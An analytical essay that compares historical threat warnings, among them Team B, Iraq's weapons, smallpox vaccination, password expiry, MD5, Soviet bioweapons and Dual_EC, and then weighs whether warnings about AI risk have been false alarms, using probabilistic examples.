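By the mid-1970s, some of President Ford's intelligence advisers thought that the CIA and other US intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. They had reason to, because the official estimate in 1964 was that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 long-range missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, examine the same secret evidence and write a rival estimate. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel's report, acknowledged that its organisers had deliberately chosen people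 with a "more somber view" of the threat.

One of Team B's arguments concerned American missile submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. Soviet scientists had spent years looking for ways to detect submarines without listening for them, such as by their wakes or their effect on the Earth's magnetic field. The official estimate was that they had little chance of succeeding within ten years. Team B found it "difficult to understand" why the Soviet Union had no system in use after so much spending. It suggested that some systems might already be in use undetected, and that more would follow.

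Critics have sometimes made this reasoning sound worse than it was. Team B cited substantial intelligence about Soviet research on such systems and lacked only evidence of a finished one. But the historian Raymond Garthoff, in a chapter of the CIA retrospective *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, wrote that Team B found it ominous to have no intelligence about their *development*.

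Team B was also right that the chance of a hidden system was above zero, but it wrongly raised that chance because no system had been found. Suppose analysts began with a 20% chance that the Soviet Union had one in use, and thought American intelligence would miss it half the time. Finding none should then have lowered the chance to about 11%. The simplest explanation was that the research had not worked, and the threat never appeared.

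Some of Team B's other claims were easier to check, but only after several years. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235. It also expected a mobile missile-defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He was not a neutral judge, because he had once worked on such estimates himself, but the number of bombers does not depend on his judgement. He also found that the official estimates were too low in the 1960s and then too high for years. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official projection of Soviet warheads exceeded the real number.

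The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) took no position on who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee approved of outside reviews and thought that the two panels on narrow technical questions had been useful, but it concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the findings of the third panel, on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart added that an intelligence estimate should judge what an adversary will probably do, as well as list what it might do. Team B had blurred the distinction between such forecasts and worst-case claims.

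Nobody knows how much the exercise added to American military spending. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks whether the panel contributed to the build-up of the 1980s. Garthoff thought the panel had little direct effect on the official estimates. The build-up also had other causes, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### Iraq's weapons

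In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear claim. The suspicion had some basis, because inspectors had uncovered a much larger nuclear programme than expected after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995.

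The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 before inspectors had finished testing the claim that it had weapons of mass destruction. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found some empty chemical warheads, and missiles that flew further than allowed, which they began to destroy. Hans Blix, who led them, later said that they had found anything at only three of the sites recommended by intelligence agencies, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix asked for months more, but the inspectors had to leave eleven days later, just before the invasion.

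Some American officials had already discounted the inspectors' results. In January Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, suggested that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence might be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. Iraq's history made that possible, but if finding weapons would have confirmed the claim that Iraq had them, finding none after hundreds of searches had to count against it, especially at sites the agencies themselves had picked.

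The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. It found only old munitions from before the 1991 Gulf War. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that the weapons did not exist. The Iraq War killed about 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States more than $800 billion in direct spending.

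### The smallpox vaccine

Fear of Iraq also contributed to a US plan to vaccinate people against smallpox, in case Iraq or terrorists had obtained the virus. Doctors had eradicated the disease by 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus. President George W. Bush announced the plan in December 2002. It would begin with about 500,000 military personnel and a similar number of health workers, followed by up to 10 million other health and emergency workers.

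The armed forces had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by the following summer. Vaccination was voluntary for civilians, and only about 39,000 accepted it in 2003. The old vaccine was known to kill one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. Doctors then found that it also carried an unexpected risk of heart inflammation, with about 20 suspected or probable cases among the civilians. Two health workers also died of heart attacks soon after vaccination, although investigators did not establish that the vaccine caused the deaths.

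Nobody could have tested the claim properly, because a vial of virus fits in a pocket and no search could have shown that no hostile group had one. The decision therefore depended on probabilities that nobody knew. Bozzette and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, calculated how likely an attack had to be before vaccinating health workers in advance would prevent more deaths than it caused. The threshold was 22% for an attack on one building and 0.2% for a large attack on airports. The government gave health workers little help in judging whether the actual chance was above those figures, and the Institute of Medicine complained in 2005 that officials had never fully explained their reasons for the programme.

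The Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired the smallpox virus, but this does not make every part of the precaution a mistake. The government also stockpiled vaccine, which harmed nobody while in storage. A newer, safer smallpox vaccine that it helped develop proved useful in 2022 against mpox, a related disease.

### Forced password changes

For decades, many employers made people change their passwords every few months. This was meant to lock out any intruder who had stolen a password without being noticed and might otherwise use it for years.

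Regular password changes help less than they seem to, even if people choose every new password at random. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker will find it. If it changes every three months, the attacker has a one-in-four chance each quarter, and so about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in the year (1 − 0.75⁴). *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2015) showed that more frequent changes can't bring this figure below about 63%.

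In practice, people often make a new password by altering the old one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had had to change their passwords every three months. They had scrambled copies of each account's successive passwords and cracked as many as they could. They then wrote a program that guessed a user's next password from an earlier one by trying common alterations, such as raising a final digit by one. With a scrambled copy to check guesses against, the program found at least 41% of the later passwords within seconds. For 17% of accounts, it needed no more than five guesses on average, few enough to try on an ordinary login page.

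An intruder who knew the old password, the kind that password changes were meant to stop, could therefore often work out the new one. The changes would still have stopped many intruders, so the study doesn't show that they are useless.

Unlike the smallpox claim, this one was easy to test for years before anyone did, because universities and companies had the necessary records. Meanwhile, the rule spread in the way Herley describes, because nobody could show it was unnecessary. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017. Under its 2025 revision, services that follow its rules must not require routine changes, but must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. Nobody has a reliable total for the time that users wasted.

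### The long warning about MD5

Cryptographers' warnings about MD5 were right, and the people who ignored them had many chances to learn that. MD5, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, turns any file into a 128-bit fingerprint. Computers used these fingerprints to check digital signatures, so security depended on nobody being able to make two different files with the same fingerprint. An attacker trying files at random would have needed about 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a matching pair.

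The first warnings about MD5 were theoretical. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a flaw in its central step, and in 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a more serious one. Neither flaw was enough to forge anything, but Dobbertin's result led experts to recommend other methods for new products, even though nobody was known to have produced two files with the same fingerprint.

In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced two different files with the same MD5 hash, in about an hour on a large computer. A sceptic could still have objected that the files were meaningless. In 2008 a team including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. To make the certificate safe, they set its expiry date in the past.

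In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had exploited weaknesses in MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature, so Windows computers accepted it as an official update. A forgotten part of Microsoft's licensing system was still signing certificates with MD5, about sixteen years after Dobbertin's warning. Stevens found that the attackers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, so they had done some research of their own in secret.

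The cryptographers never needed to show that such attackers existed. They kept producing stronger demonstrations, each making the next claim more credible, and better fingerprinting methods were available throughout.

### Soviet bioweapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and soon afterwards it secretly expanded its programme to make them. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

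For more than a decade, outsiders could not establish what had caused the outbreak, because the Soviet government, the suspected party, controlled the city, the hospital records and the witnesses. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first thought contaminated meat was a plausible cause. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

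Meselson and colleagues then visited Sverdlovsk and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They worked out where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most of these places were in a narrow strip that began at the military laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April, which airborne spores would explain and tainted meat would not. Officials could not change this pattern by confiscating records.

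The programme had employed tens of thousands of people, so the Americans who suspected it had, if anything, underestimated it. But American suspicions were not always right. In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading poison over villages in South-East Asia, where refugees described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen in the droppings of wild bees. The government has never withdrawn the accusation, but most scientists who have studied the samples reject it.

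### A possible back door

The warning about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption depends, concerned an adversary whose intentions nobody could test. NIST published the method as a standard in 2006, using two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, supplied by the NSA. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding that number from the original point and the result is extremely hard.

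The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It uses s × Q to produce its output and s × P to produce its next secret number. At a conference in 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out what would happen if somebody knew a number *d* for which P = d × Q:

d × (s × Q) = s × P

Someone who knew *d* could multiply the point behind the output by *d* to learn the next secret number and predict everything that followed. The output leaves out 16 bits, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities in very little time. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have started with *d*. Shumow and Ferguson said explicitly that they were not accusing anyone of doing so.

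Anyone could check the equation, though nobody outside the NSA could check whether it knew *d*. Engineers could remove the danger by choosing new points in a way that ruled out a secret, or by using one of the standard's other generators, which were faster. Some companies kept Dual_EC. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST dropped Dual_EC the next year. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the company's own version of Q, which would have let whoever held the matching secret read supposedly private traffic, so the design was dangerous regardless of who had chosen the points.

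### The cases compared

| Case | Could people test the claim at the time? | What they did, and the cost | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Japanese Americans, 1942 | Partly. DeWitt ignored the results. | The army removed 120,000 people, who lost up to $2 billion. | No documented sabotage or spying on the West Coast |
| Team B's hidden submarine detectors, 1976 | Only weakly, because the Soviet Union could hide them | The panel pressed for a darker estimate. Nobody knows the cost. | The threat did not appear. |
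| Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003 | Yes. The invasion cut the inspections short. | A war that cost more than $800 billion and over 100,000 lives | No active stockpiles or nuclear programme |
| Smallpox attack, 2003 | Hardly at all | About 39,000 civilians and over 450,000 military personnel received the vaccine. | No attack, and no direct evidence that Iraq had the virus |
| Regular password changes | Yes, but for decades hardly anyone tried | Users lost time and chose predictable passwords. | Many new passwords were easy to guess from old ones. |
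| Weakness of MD5, from 1993 | Yes. Researchers tested it repeatedly. | Many companies delayed a fairly cheap replacement. | Flame's makers used it in a real attack. |
| Soviet bioweapons, from the 1970s | Not reliably, until outsiders reached the site | Governments protested but could not inspect. | A huge secret programme existed. |
| A back door in Dual_EC, 2007 | The mathematics, yes. The NSA's intentions, no. | Some companies kept using it. | An intruder exploited the design in Juniper's firewalls. |

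In most of the false alarms, people could check at least part of the claim, but they either ignored the results or never looked. The list of false alarms is biased towards suggesting that careless believers are a bigger problem than untestable claims, because a false claim gets onto it only after somebody finds out that it is false. If a government acted on a false claim that nobody could ever test, it would probably still believe the claim, and the case would not be on the list.

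The list also doesn't show how often warnings are right. People remember these cases because they ended in disgrace or vindication, and a different selection could produce almost any proportion of false alarms.

Successful precautions are especially easy to miss. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Programmers replied that their repairs had prevented failures. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. That suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though those countries also benefited from software that other people had repaired.

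It is fairer to judge a precaution by whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time than by whether the threat turned out to be real. DeWitt and the planners of the Iraq war did badly by that standard. Both chose extremely harmful measures while less harmful ones were already working. The FBI was arresting individual suspects in 1942, and inspectors were searching Iraq in 2003. But replacing MD5 or Dual_EC took so little effort that nobody needed to prove that an attacker existed.

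A ban on superintelligence would be closer in cost to the first kind of measure than to the second. Its supporters can fairly reply that people could have recovered from a failure in any of these cases. Even Flame's victims could repair their computers. If a failure would be irreversible, waiting is more dangerous, but that isn't evidence that the threat is real.

### False alarms about AI

Critics say that people who warn about AI have raised false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 some campaigners wanted strict controls on any model trained with more than about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Companies had already released models above that level and have since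 released far larger ones, and no catastrophe has followed. Critics add that people have greeted many new technologies with alarm, as when Victorian doctors worried that the shaking of trains could drive passengers mad.

Defenders answer that most of these claims were not failed predictions of disaster. A campaigner who wants controls at a certain level may think the chance of disaster at that level is only 1%, and so would expect a year without one. OpenAI described its decision about GPT-2 partly as an experiment in releasing models cautiously. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2023 that machines might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a false alarm until 2043.

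They also reject the comparison with trains. Nobody with relevant expertise thought railways would kill everyone, whereas Hinton and other leading AI researchers take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Physicists also broadly agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, and AI researchers have no such agreement about AI.

These are good answers to the charge that many specific predictions have failed, but they do less to show that the warnings deserve belief. Someone who never names a date or a level of capability cannot raise a false alarm, but also cannot build a record of correct predictions. Campaigners also lose credibility when they propose a threshold for emergency controls that soon looks absurdly low, even if they never predicted disaster at that level, because the public reasonably takes the proposal as a sign of what they expect.

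In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers had good reason to distrust the boy, but they should still have checked his last warning. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of warnings correct, or careless, with 10% correct. After three false alarms, the listener should be more than 99% sure that the warner is careless. The chance that the fourth warning is correct has fallen from 50% to about 10%, which is still high enough to justify checking for a wolf.

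The answer depends largely on how often careless warners are right. If they are right once in a million times, the fourth warning is almost worthless, and the listener has to look for other evidence, such as tracks. For AI, the listener has to examine the arguments and experiments directly. One campaigner's bad record is weak evidence about a different researcher's results, just as the yellow rain claim was weak evidence about Sverdlovsk.

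The danger may also grow with each new model. Suppose people walk one at a time onto a frozen lake and stand together in the middle. An onlooker thinks there is a 50% chance that the ice will hold ten people. The other 50% is split evenly among the ten, with a 5% chance that the ice breaks when the first person steps on, 5% when the second does, and so on. After five people have walked out safely, the chance that the ice will break at all has fallen from 50% to 33%, so the critics are right that the onlooker should be less worried overall. But the chance that it breaks under the *next* person has risen from 5% to 6.7%, because the cases in which it broke earlier have been ruled out.

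If people step onto a frozen lake one at a time, an onlooker who shouts each time that the ice is about to break deserves to lose credibility after five people have stepped on safely. An onlooker who put the chance of a break at 5% for the first person and 6.7% for the sixth should keep their credibility, because five safe steps don't show that those estimates were wrong. People who warn about AI seldom give a separate probability for each new generation of models. If they did, critics could check whether disasters, or the smaller failures that ought to come first, happened about as often as predicted.
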